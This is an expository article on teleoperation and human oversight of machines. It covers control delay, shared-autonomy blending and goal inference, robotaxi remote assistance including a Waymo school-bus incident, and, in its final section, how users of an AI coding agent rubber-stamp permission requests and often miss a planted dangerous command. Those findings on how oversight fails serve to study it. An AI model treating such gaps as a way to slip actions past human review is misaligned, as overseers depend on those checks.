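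Khalil and Kwon had a computer, rather than a person, keep a simulated car in its lane using delayed video in 180 runs at a target speed of 30 km/h. The car completed every route with a one-way video delay of 0.15 seconds, but fewer than half at 0.225 seconds. Adding a command delay made the car perform worse. The formula predicts this kind of sudden collapse for a controller with fixed settings, but a human driver would probably have slowed down first.

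Laboratory studies may exaggerate the difficulty for professionals, because many participants are beginners. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field test of displays for remote driving, 13 of the 18 participants had little or no experience of teleoperation. Experience seems to matter. The Las Vegas researchers analysed 183 times when a safety driver in the car had to step in because of the remote driver's performance, such as braking late for a traffic sign. This happened most often with remote drivers who had less than 200 kilometres of practice.

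Practice can't shorten the delay, however. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* considered its car, which could take 0.75 seconds to respond, safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed the car travels about 4 metres in 0.75 seconds, the same distance a car at 50 km/h travels in 0.3 seconds.

### Feeling what the machine touches

Some remote arms let the operator feel contact as well as see it. Sensors measure the forces on the remote arm, and motors in the operator's control arm push back with the same forces. If the tunnel robot presses a scraper against the lining, the operator feels the lining's resistance. Even without delay, the weight and friction of both arms mask some of this feeling.

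Delayed force feedback can make the arm unstable, because the hand that feels the force also gives the commands. Suppose the scraper touches the lining and the force arrives 0.6 seconds late. The operator feels nothing and keeps pushing. Then the control arm shoves the operator's hand back, which commands the scraper to retreat. A moment later the force disappears, the hand jerks forward and the scraper hits the lining harder than before. Sheridan reports that both theory and experiments show this instability when delayed force is fed continuously to the controlling hand. Moving and waiting no longer prevents instability, because the force moves the hand during the wait.

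Making contact feel more realistic increases the risk of instability. Brick is stiff, so pressing a millimetre further produces a much larger force. To feel like brick, the control arm has to return that force in full. This requires a high gain, and a high-gain loop can become unstable with only a short delay. Designers can steady the arm by weakening the force or adding friction, but the wall then feels soft and the operator may miss a light contact.

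As a compromise, Sheridan suggests returning only sudden or large forces to the operator's hand, and only for a moment. During that moment the system would reduce or cut off the operator's commands, and afterwards the control arm would go back to where it was before the contact. Another option is to show touch information on a screen or apply it to skin elsewhere on the body, so that the operator learns of the contact without a push on the controlling hand.

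### Predicting the delayed picture

If engineers can't remove a delay, a computer can still estimate what the operator would see without it. In the predictive display Sheridan describes, the operator's commands go to both the real arm and a computer model of it, which appears as a stick figure drawn over the delayed video. When the operator moves the controls, the stick figure moves at once and the arm in the video catches up later. The operator can make longer moves with more confidence, which saves several rounds of moving and waiting.

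A display for remote driving could similarly draw the car's outline ahead of the position that the delayed picture implies, by about 4 metres at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.3 seconds. The driver would then correct the estimated current error instead of an old error, which would reduce T in the stability formula. Frank describes an automatic version, the Smith predictor, in which a controller uses a model of the process to predict the result of its current input before the delayed result arrives.

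The prediction's accuracy depends on the model. An unexpected current in the tunnel or ice on a road could move the real machine away from its predicted position, and a longer delay gives that error more time to grow. A model of the operator's own vehicle also can't show a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the camera took the picture. The car that cut in during Han and colleagues' simulation was a similar hazard. They still recommend predictive displays, along with orders such as "change lane" instead of continuous steering, but they have not yet tested either remedy.

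### Tesla's last resort

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked companies with self-driving vehicles whether their remote staff ever drive the vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only give information or advice to the vehicle, which stays in control. May Mobility and Waymo also said they do not drive vehicles remotely. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but at the time of its reply had never used it outside training.

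Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, allows remote driving in rare cases. In its reply of 26 March 2026, the company called it a last resort, after staff have tried every other available intervention. It is meant to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. According to the letter, remote driving begins only from a standstill, although another passage allows it to begin at up to 2 mph. The car's software must first grant access, and the system checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts any commands. The software then limits the speed to 10 mph.

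These rules deal with delay sensibly. Starting from a standstill gives the operator time to study the scene, and nobody has to take over a moving car while watching delayed video. At 10 mph (16 km/h), a car travels about 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, about a third of what it would cover at 50 km/h. The operator can also stop and wait, as Ferrell's operators did.

Markey had asked for average and worst-case latency, but Tesla gave neither in its reply. If the delay reached 0.75 seconds, the car would travel 3.4 metres before it responded, which is a long way when a pedestrian or parked car is nearby. The limits are Tesla's own description of its rules and don't show how well remote driving has worked in practice.

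### Where teleoperation works

Teleoperation is most useful for jobs that are too dangerous or expensive for a person to do on site and too unpredictable to automate. Sheridan makes this argument for teleoperation in space, where many tasks are one of a kind. Teleoperation works best if the machine can stop at any point without making things worse. With the tunnel robot resting on the floor, an operator in a distant office could examine an odd-looking crack from several angles, and a one-second delay would do little more than slow the inspection.

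Remote driving is a poor choice when the machine has to react faster than pictures can reach the operator and commands can return. Examples include driving at normal speed in traffic and pressing a tool against a hard surface over a slow link. An unreliable connection makes both worse, since the machine must be able to stop safely by itself if the pictures stop arriving. Khalil and Kwon's software, for instance, checks the age of each picture and brakes if it can't find the lane for too long.

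For longer delays, the operator can use command mode to give the machine whole tasks. In McCandlish's simulation, operators could call up automatic routines for picking up a block, finding the hole and setting the block down. The routines reduced the need for close watching more than they saved time, and operators needed more training to use them. Operators can also use shared control, in which an onboard computer makes the quick corrections.

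## Sharing the controls

When the tunnel robot's operator and its onboard computer share the thrusters, designers need a rule for combining their commands into one movement. In blending, a computer takes a weighted average of the two commands. In haptic shared control, the person and a motor push on the same stick or steering wheel, and its resulting position controls the machine.

Researchers who work on robot arms often call this shared autonomy. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa trace the idea to 1963, when Goertz proposed arms that handled radioactive material remotely and could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise.

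### Blending two commands

Let h be the person's command, m the machine's command and a the machine's share, between 0 and 1. The machine then carries out

(1 − a) · h + a · m.

The computer's share of control, a, ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the computer does. Suppose the operator pushes the tunnel robot towards the lining at 20 centimetres per second, while the computer, which measures that the robot is too close, commands 10 centimetres per second the other way. At a = 0.5, the robot keeps approaching at 5 centimetres per second. At a = 0.8, it backs away at 4 centimetres per second.

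The commands can be speeds, forces or positions, according to a review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*. The robot's share, *a*, can stay fixed or vary, for example with the distance to an obstacle. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that most earlier forms of assistance fit the same formula. For instance, when a robot arm takes over the last few centimetres of a grasp, *a* jumps from 0 to 1.

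Designers can also avoid averaging the person's and the robot's commands by giving each control of different parts of the movement. Farhadi and colleagues describe arrangements in which the person positions a gripper while the robot controls its angle or the force of its grip, so no direction of movement receives two commands. This doesn't work for tasks that can't be divided neatly, such as steering round an obstacle.

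### Feeling the machine's push

A person using an ordinary joystick can't feel when the system blends their command with its own, because the stick moves freely even when the robot carries out only a fifth of the person's command. Haptic shared control lets the person feel the difference between the two commands as force on the stick.

Suppose a car's computer has a motor that pulls the steering wheel towards an angle m, like a spring with stiffness k. The driver's arms pull it towards an angle h with stiffness j. Ignoring friction and the forces from the tyres, the wheel settles where the two pulls balance:

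(j · h + k · m)/(j + k).

This is a blend in which the computer's share is k/(j + k), but the driver can change the share by stiffening their arms. If the driver tries to turn the wheel 10 degrees left, the computer's target is 10 degrees right, and the driver's arms and the motor are equally stiff, the wheel stays straight. If the driver's arms become three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel turns 5 degrees left. The driver also feels the pull to the right, which reveals the disagreement before the car has moved far. The motor's guidance acts as a soft limit as long as the driver can overpower it with deliberate effort.

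Resisting the computer's guidance takes effort, though, and a tired or hesitant driver may follow it even when it is wrong. On a slow link, guidance calculated from old measurements could also destabilise the operator's hand in the same way as delayed contact forces.

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) tested guidance designed to convey the robot's intended movement, using both joysticks and haptic controllers. In interviews afterwards, ten participants preferred the guidance, and one preferred each of the two alternatives. The researchers did not directly compare measurements from the two kinds of controller because the controllers differed in too many other ways. The result supports showing people the robot's intended movement, but it doesn't show how much haptic feedback helps.

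### Inferring the person's goal

A system can keep a robot from hitting a wall without knowing where the operator wants to go, but it needs to know the goal to help the robot reach a particular crack. The operator could select the crack on a screen, but Dragan and Srinivasa point out that inferring the goal from movement is often faster and lets the person change their mind partway.

A common method keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates it by Bayes' rule. After each movement, the computer multiplies the old probability of a goal by the chance that a person heading for that goal would make that movement. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

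Suppose one crack lies ahead to the left and another to the right, and the computer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Its designers assume that operators push the stick towards their goal half the time, straight ahead a quarter of the time and towards the other side a quarter of the time. The operator pushes left. Multiplying each crack's starting probability by the chance of a left push if that crack is the goal gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the left crack and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the right. Dividing each by their total, 0.375, gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

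The computer also needs a rule for turning these probabilities into a share of control. One measure of confidence, which Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) use in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* to illustrate how assistance can grow, is the largest probability minus the smallest. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the goals. They scale it so that complete uncertainty is 1 and certainty is 0, and the machine's share is 1 minus the entropy. The two rules give quite different results:

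| Operator's pushes | Probability of left crack | Machine's share, by difference | Machine's share, by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Left, left | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Left, left, left | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Left, left, left, right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

After three pushes to the left, the machine has over three quarters of the control under one rule and half under the other. Choosing between the rules means deciding how cautious the machine should be. Under either rule, a single push to the right gives some control back to the operator.

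Real systems need a better model of how people move. Dragan and Srinivasa, and Javdani and colleagues, assume that people roughly minimise a cost function, such as distance, and that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. A simple version measures how much longer the route to each goal is through the robot's present position than directly from the start. Suppose this detour adds 1.2 metres to the trip to the left crack but only 0.2 metres to the trip to the right one. With one unit of cost per metre and equal starting probabilities, the weights are exp(−1.2) = 0.30 and exp(−0.2) = 0.82. The right crack then has a probability of 0.73, even if the left one is closer.

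Eye movements can provide more evidence, because people tend to look at what they are about to reach for. Genua and colleagues put an eye tracker on the operator's monitor and counted only steady looks of at least a tenth of a second, since people take in little while their eyes jump from one object to another.

Javdani and colleagues warn that any such method can reinforce its own guesses. If the computer guesses that the operator wants the left crack, moves the robot left, and then counts that movement as evidence of what the operator wants, its confidence in the guess will rise. The researchers therefore update the probabilities only from the operator's inputs.

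### How two safe paths make an unsafe one

Even a correct guess about the goal can lead to a collision. Suppose a fallen beam lies directly ahead of the tunnel robot, with both cracks beyond it. The operator steers 10 degrees left to go round it and the computer steers 10 degrees right. Either path would be safe. Counting left as negative, the blend is

(1 − a) · (−10) + a · 10 = 20a − 10 degrees.

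With equal shares, the answer is 0 and the robot swims straight into the beam.

Adjusting the shares hardly helps. If the robot has to turn at least 7 degrees to clear the beam, every value of a between 0.15 and 0.85 causes a collision. Below that range the computer contributes very little, and above it the computer overrides an operator who had chosen a safe path. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes the same dilemma and proves more generally that averaging gives the best compromise if the person and the machine each have a single best path with the alternatives clustered around it, but generally does not if either has several separate good options, such as left and right.

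Trautman ran no experiments, but others have since found the failure in practice. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used a search algorithm to look for layouts and human inputs that made a simulated robot arm fail. When the simulated person and the robot headed for opposite sides of an obstacle, blending caused collisions even if the person steered almost perfectly. The researchers also reproduced scenarios from the search on a real arm with a joystick.

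A haptic system with equal stiffness would also go straight ahead, but the driver would feel the opposing pull and could steer harder if there were time.

### Choosing a path instead of averaging

Trautman's remedy is to have the computer plan over both inputs together. It scores each possible path on safety and efficiency, then multiplies the score by a measure of agreement with the person. One such measure is

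exp(−d²/2γ),

where d is the angle between the path and the one the person wants, and γ sets how much disagreement the computer tolerates. Say the computer gives the route to the right of the beam 0.6, the route to the left 0.4 and the blocked route almost nothing. Let γ be 100. The left route matches the operator's choice exactly and keeps its 0.4. The right route is 20 degrees away from it, so it drops to 0.6 × exp(−2) = 0.08. The robot goes left, as the operator wanted, although the computer slightly preferred the right. If the operator had steered straight at the beam, both routes would have been equally far from that choice and the robot would have gone right.

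Genua and colleagues put the blend into the planning too. Their software plans ten steps ahead and looks for the movement with the lowest total of

H · (distance from the operator's commanded position)² + (1 − H) · Σ p · (distance from each goal)²,

where H is the entropy and p is the probability of each goal. (The full version has scaling factors and a term for rotation.) The software considers only paths that stay at least a minimum distance from every obstacle. A blend of two commands offers no such protection, because it is calculated without checking where the average leads.

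Many systems predict the most likely goal and then help with that one, so they can offer little help while the goals are equally likely. Javdani and colleagues' method, hindsight optimisation, helps with all the goals at once. For each possible movement, it estimates the remaining cost of reaching every goal and averages these costs, giving more weight to more likely goals. The exact calculation is too hard, so the method assumes that the true goal will become known immediately after the next movement.

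Suppose both cracks are 3 metres ahead, one a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right, with no beam in the way. If the robot swims a metre straight ahead, it will be 2.24 metres from each crack. If it swims a metre towards the left crack, it will be 2.16 metres from that one and 2.44 metres from the other, an average of 2.30. Swimming straight ahead is better while the probabilities are equal, so the computer can start helping before the operator has shown any preference.

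Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that this method avoided the collisions but failed in another way. When one bottle stood behind another and the simulated person aimed for the far one, the arm got stuck at the near one. The software's cost estimate fell sharply near any object, so passing the near bottle made it look like the goal. The person's small corrections and the robot's pull then cancelled out. Pushing the joystick as far as it would go freed the arm, but the person had to work against the robot. Removing the drop in estimated cost fixed the examples they checked.

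They also suggest allowing for the chance that people switch goals. In the example with two cracks, ten pushes to the left would make the odds 1,024 to 1, and the operator would need ten pushes to the right to bring them back to even. If the computer assumed a 5 per cent chance of a switch before each push, the probability of the left crack would level off at about 0.95, and three pushes to the right would be enough.

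Sometimes the person's goal isn't on the computer's list. *GUIDER* (2026) describes an earlier system, by Zurek and colleagues, that checks whether any goal on its list can still explain the person's behaviour and returns control to the person when its confidence drops.

### Early user studies

Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to grasp the farther of two objects on a table, using a robot arm that followed their own body movements. Some tasks were easy, while others put the target at the edge of what the interface could reach. The experimenters also controlled whether the robot predicted the right object. The robot gave either "timid" or "aggressive" assistance, and in both modes its share of control grew as the arm approached the predicted object. It took over completely only in the aggressive mode, once its confidence in the prediction passed a threshold.

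Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right, and 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive than with timid assistance. The 19.4-second difference is misleading on its own, because the experimenters made the robot predict wrongly half the time. They estimated that aggressive assistance would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, all eight people were faster with aggressive assistance.

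People mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, the two modes took about the same time and opinions were split. Some people chose timid assistance even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot without realising they were no longer in control. The longer version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the machine's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

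Task difficulty may explain why earlier studies found different preferences for autonomy. Dragan and Srinivasa cite one study in which people preferred full autonomy for a complicated simulated movement, and another in which people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control for grasping objects. Autonomy saved a lot of time in the first study but little or none in the second.

Javdani and colleagues had ten people, all with experience in robotics, use two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person used both hindsight optimisation and a version of Dragan and Srinivasa's blending. Hindsight optimisation was significantly faster and needed significantly less input. But people's average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation). They also rated blending higher, at 4.9 to 4.1, when asked how much they would like to use each system.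 Neither preference result was statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that people preferred the slower system.

The participants' comments and recordings make the hint more believable. People noticed that they were faster with hindsight optimisation, but one disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own. Those who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the work and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot, though the one whose recordings the researchers show in detail was still faster with hindsight optimisation. Some thought they might come to like the system with more practice.

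*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), a longer article from the same line of research, added a study of robot-assisted feeding with 23 participants and four control modes. More autonomy made the task faster but made people feel less in control, and their preferences were again mixed.

### Newer systems

Studies from 2026 suggest that people don't always have to trade control for speed. In a test by Genua and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, 20 people used a game controller to pick items out of a container with a robot, in a set order and with six possible goals. A new shared-control method cut retrieval time by at least 61 per cent and human input by at least 60 per cent compared with two other shared-control methods. Participants also said they felt in control and found the robot predictable.

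These are large gains, but it is hard to tell what caused them. The two rival methods set the machine's share of control by its distance from objects, which works badly when objects are close together, and only the new method used eye tracking. A fairer test of the entropy rule would give all three methods the same eye-tracking data.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does not rely on a fixed list of goals. A large language model reads a description of the scene and of what the person has already done or rejected, then proposes likely next goals. After the person opens an oven, for instance, it might propose putting food inside. The system uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal from the person's joystick movements, and returns full control to the person if no goal fits. The language model also writes the code for the robot's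 assistance and revises it based on the person's corrections.

In tabletop tasks with 12 participants, this shared-control method reduced steering time and improved user satisfaction compared with other such methods. The generated skills still produced small errors that people had to fix, which is a good reason to keep sharing control until the task is finished. An earlier system, CASPER, automated the whole skill only after the person's goal was confirmed.

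Recent work on driving is more theoretical. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) treat shared driving as a game between the automation and a driver. They build a simplified model of the driver from a psychological simulation, then check whether the automation has a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. A slight alert may be enough if the car can detect inattention early, but otherwise the car needs to be able to brake. No real drivers took part, so the safety guarantee depends on how accurately the simulation represents them.

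Most of the evidence on robot arms comes from students and other people without disabilities, although many of these robots are meant for people who can't easily use their own arms. Small studies of first impressions can't show whether someone who depends on a robot arm for every meal would value speed or control more than a student volunteer does.

Some of the discomfort may come from not knowing what the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that people without this knowledge keep steering when the robot has already identified the right goal, and notice a wrong guess only after the robot has moved well off course. It proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its goal obvious early, such as heading clearly towards one object. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) cautions that movement alone may not reveal what the robot has inferred, and examines visual and sound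 signals instead in a study of 25 people.

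## Machines that run themselves and ask people for help

A person who shares the controls with a robot has to pay attention throughout the task. When robots run almost autonomously, people help only occasionally, so a small team can look after a large fleet. This works only if the robot can detect when it needs help, and if the person who answers can understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds.

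### How a driverless car asks for help

Robotaxi companies refer to their remote assistance workers as "agents". In its reply to Senator Markey, Motional described a typical request for help. A car arrives at a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. Its software recognises that the situation is ambiguous, stops the car safely and sends details of the scene and a proposed plan to an agent in Las Vegas. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger.

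The vehicle also has to stay safe if no answer comes. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection, and the company may send staff to a car that an agent can't help. Aurora requires its driverless lorries to stay safe if an agent never responds, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, has its cars ask for help more freely. According to Waymo's letter of February 2026, a car may send a question as an extra check even when its software could confidently proceed. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it settles the question before an agent answers. The questions range from whether the car is clean to how it could get past an obstacle, and agents may answer only the types they have passed a test on. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions and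 the police.

Companies try to reduce the need for help. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 per cent by early 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

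Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. By the fan-out formula, one person can serve 43 machines if each runs alone for 42 times as long as a request takes. If a request took 30 seconds, each car would have to run for 21 minutes between requests. This is only a rough guide, because some cars will be parked or charging, and one road closure could make many cars request help at once.

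Waymo's agents wait in a pool, answer a question from whichever car needs help, and return to the pool. This uses their time efficiently, but an agent sees each scene for the first time when the question arrives, whereas a safety driver in the car would have watched it develop.

The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A remote driver would struggle with such delays, but they matter less to an agent who gives advice. The exchange takes seconds, presumably mostly for reading and thinking, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. Changes in the scene during those seconds matter more. A gap in the traffic may have closed by the time the agent recommends using it, so the car has to check the advice before acting on it.

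### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights flashed, and two stop arms extended from the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. It was a clear day and the road was dry. The street has two through-lanes each way, a turning lane and no central divider.

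An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

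This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board had not determined the probable cause when it published the report in March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

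Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, but for a different reason. Waymo described the earlier fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Some cars stopped for a school bus and then moved off too soon because their software classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. The update stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way. It would not have helped a car that received a wrong answer from a person.

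The problem continued, and by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when pupils use the buses (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The NTSB later began investigating another case, from 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). It is unclear how many of these cases involved a remote agent.

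### Unsafe paths and false answers

Before the Austin case became widely known, robotaxi companies had assured Markey that their cars could refuse bad advice. In its letter, Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Motional's cars will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path, whatever the agent suggests. Nuro said more broadly that its software is designed to override any remote assistant's input that could create a safety risk, but did not explain how the software recognises such input.

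The Austin car followed the bad advice anyway. The type of advice probably matters a great deal, but the NTSB has not yet reported the cause, so any explanation is an interpretation of the published facts.

When an agent suggests a path, the car can check it. Its cameras, radar and lasers measure where things are, and its software predicts where they will go. If a cyclist is about to cross the path, the car has its own evidence against the suggestion.

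When an agent answers a question, the car may have nothing to check the answer against. The Waymo car in Austin asked about the bus's signals, presumably because its own evidence was not good enough, so it was unlikely to be able to tell reliably if the answer was wrong. The path was probably clear, since the car passed the bus without hitting anything, and a check for obstacles would not have detected a problem. The danger was that a child might step into the road.

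A small calculation shows how much one answer can change. Suppose the software puts the probability that the bus's signals are active at 0.6, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" reduces the probability to

(0.6 × 0.02)/(0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) = 0.03.

The numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer. But the example shows how a one-word answer could change a car's decision from staying put to driving off. A 3 per cent chance of passing a bus that is loading children is far too high when the car could wait a minute instead.

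Designers could require more evidence for an answer that permits a risky action than for one that forbids it. One "Yes" would be enough to keep the car stopped, but after a "No" the car would wait until a second agent agreed or its own sensors found some confirmation. In the example, a second independent "No" would cut the probability to about 0.0006. But two people looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller. Cars would also spend more time waiting behind parked buses.

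Some of these promises are therefore easier to keep than others. Motional's example concerns an object in the path, which a car can usually detect. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a car can only compare guidance with what it has perceived. If it misreads the scene in the same way as the agent, it will find no conflict.

### Markey's criticisms

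*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven companies, uses the Austin case to question the assurance that cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also raises the possibility that the agent had no American driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The published facts make both explanations look unlikely. The agent worked in Michigan rather than abroad, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a few tenths of a second old should have shown them too.

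Markey's concern about licences applies mainly to the half of Waymo's agents who work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences. No other company has a similar policy. Waymo replied that it trains these agents on local American road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. A foreign licence doesn't show that an agent understands American school-bus signals, but the Austin mistake suggests that working in the United States doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. A test on the specific question an agent has to answer would therefore be more useful than a licence from either country.

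The companies' typical one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Markey's office took the variation to mean that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cited Neumeier and colleagues' finding about remote driving at 300 milliseconds, but acknowledged that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The companies argued that the comparison with remote driving is wrong because their agents don't drive, though Tesla's staff sometimes do at low speed. The argument is good as long as the car can manage without help until the answer arrives.

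The strongest criticism is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests would not be informative, because the cars resolve most of them alone, and that detailed figures would help competitors. The first argument has some merit, but Waymo could avoid the problem by publishing how many answers changed what a car did.

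Waymo's staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often its cars request help. The cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, an agent working nonstop could answer 120 an hour, or one every 2.8 miles. The true rate is probably much lower, since agents need spare time for busy periods, but outsiders can't tell whether cars need an answer every 10 miles or every 1,000.

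Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and began working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### Software agents that stop for permission

AI software agents are programs that use tools to act on a person's behalf, for example by running code or sending messages. Like robotaxis, they work alone and stop to consult people. A robotaxi requests help when its software is unsure, but a software agent often has to ask because its next action is of a type that requires permission, however confident it is.

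Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, is the best-documented example. By default, it originally asked permission each time before writing to a file or running a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Users could approve each request, allow certain commands in advance or turn the requests off.

Claude Code also stops for reasons of its own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed stretches of work and 500,000 interruptions by users. An AI model sorted the reasons, so the shares are approximate. The most common were:

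| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
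| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This pattern is sensible, but it doesn't show that the agent stopped to ask at the right moments.

People supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to about 9 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer checking each step in advance and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but many interruptions had nothing to do with safety. Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem in time, so it would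 not stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

### Why approvals become routine

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

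Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less at stake than a programmer working on a real product, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of the requests with an automatic check. But low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, because the testers had no more at stake at the beginning than at the end.

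Users also have an incentive to approve requests without reading them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. Reading them all would take almost three hours for each dangerous request, while approving them all unread would be faster and right 99.9 per cent of the time. Each harmless approval also makes the next request seem less worth reading. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either turned off the permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

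Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even testers who had seen few requests missed about five in six dangerous commands. Asking less often would help but would not fix the problem. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. A programmer busy with another task may lack all three when an unfamiliar command appears.

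Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them for a whole task, but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of the plans were surely rejected over taste rather than danger. The higher rate still suggests that people read the plans, perhaps because plans come up less often and describe the work in terms they care about. A plan can't replace every later check, because the agent may depart from it or choose a harmful command to carry out a reasonable step.

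Another option is to ask only about actions with serious consequences. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, about 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would make about one request for every 125 actions. But it would have to identify them correctly, and how serious an action is can depend on the circumstances. Publishing code to a company's private store may be routine, while publishing the same code to a public one could reveal the company's secrets.

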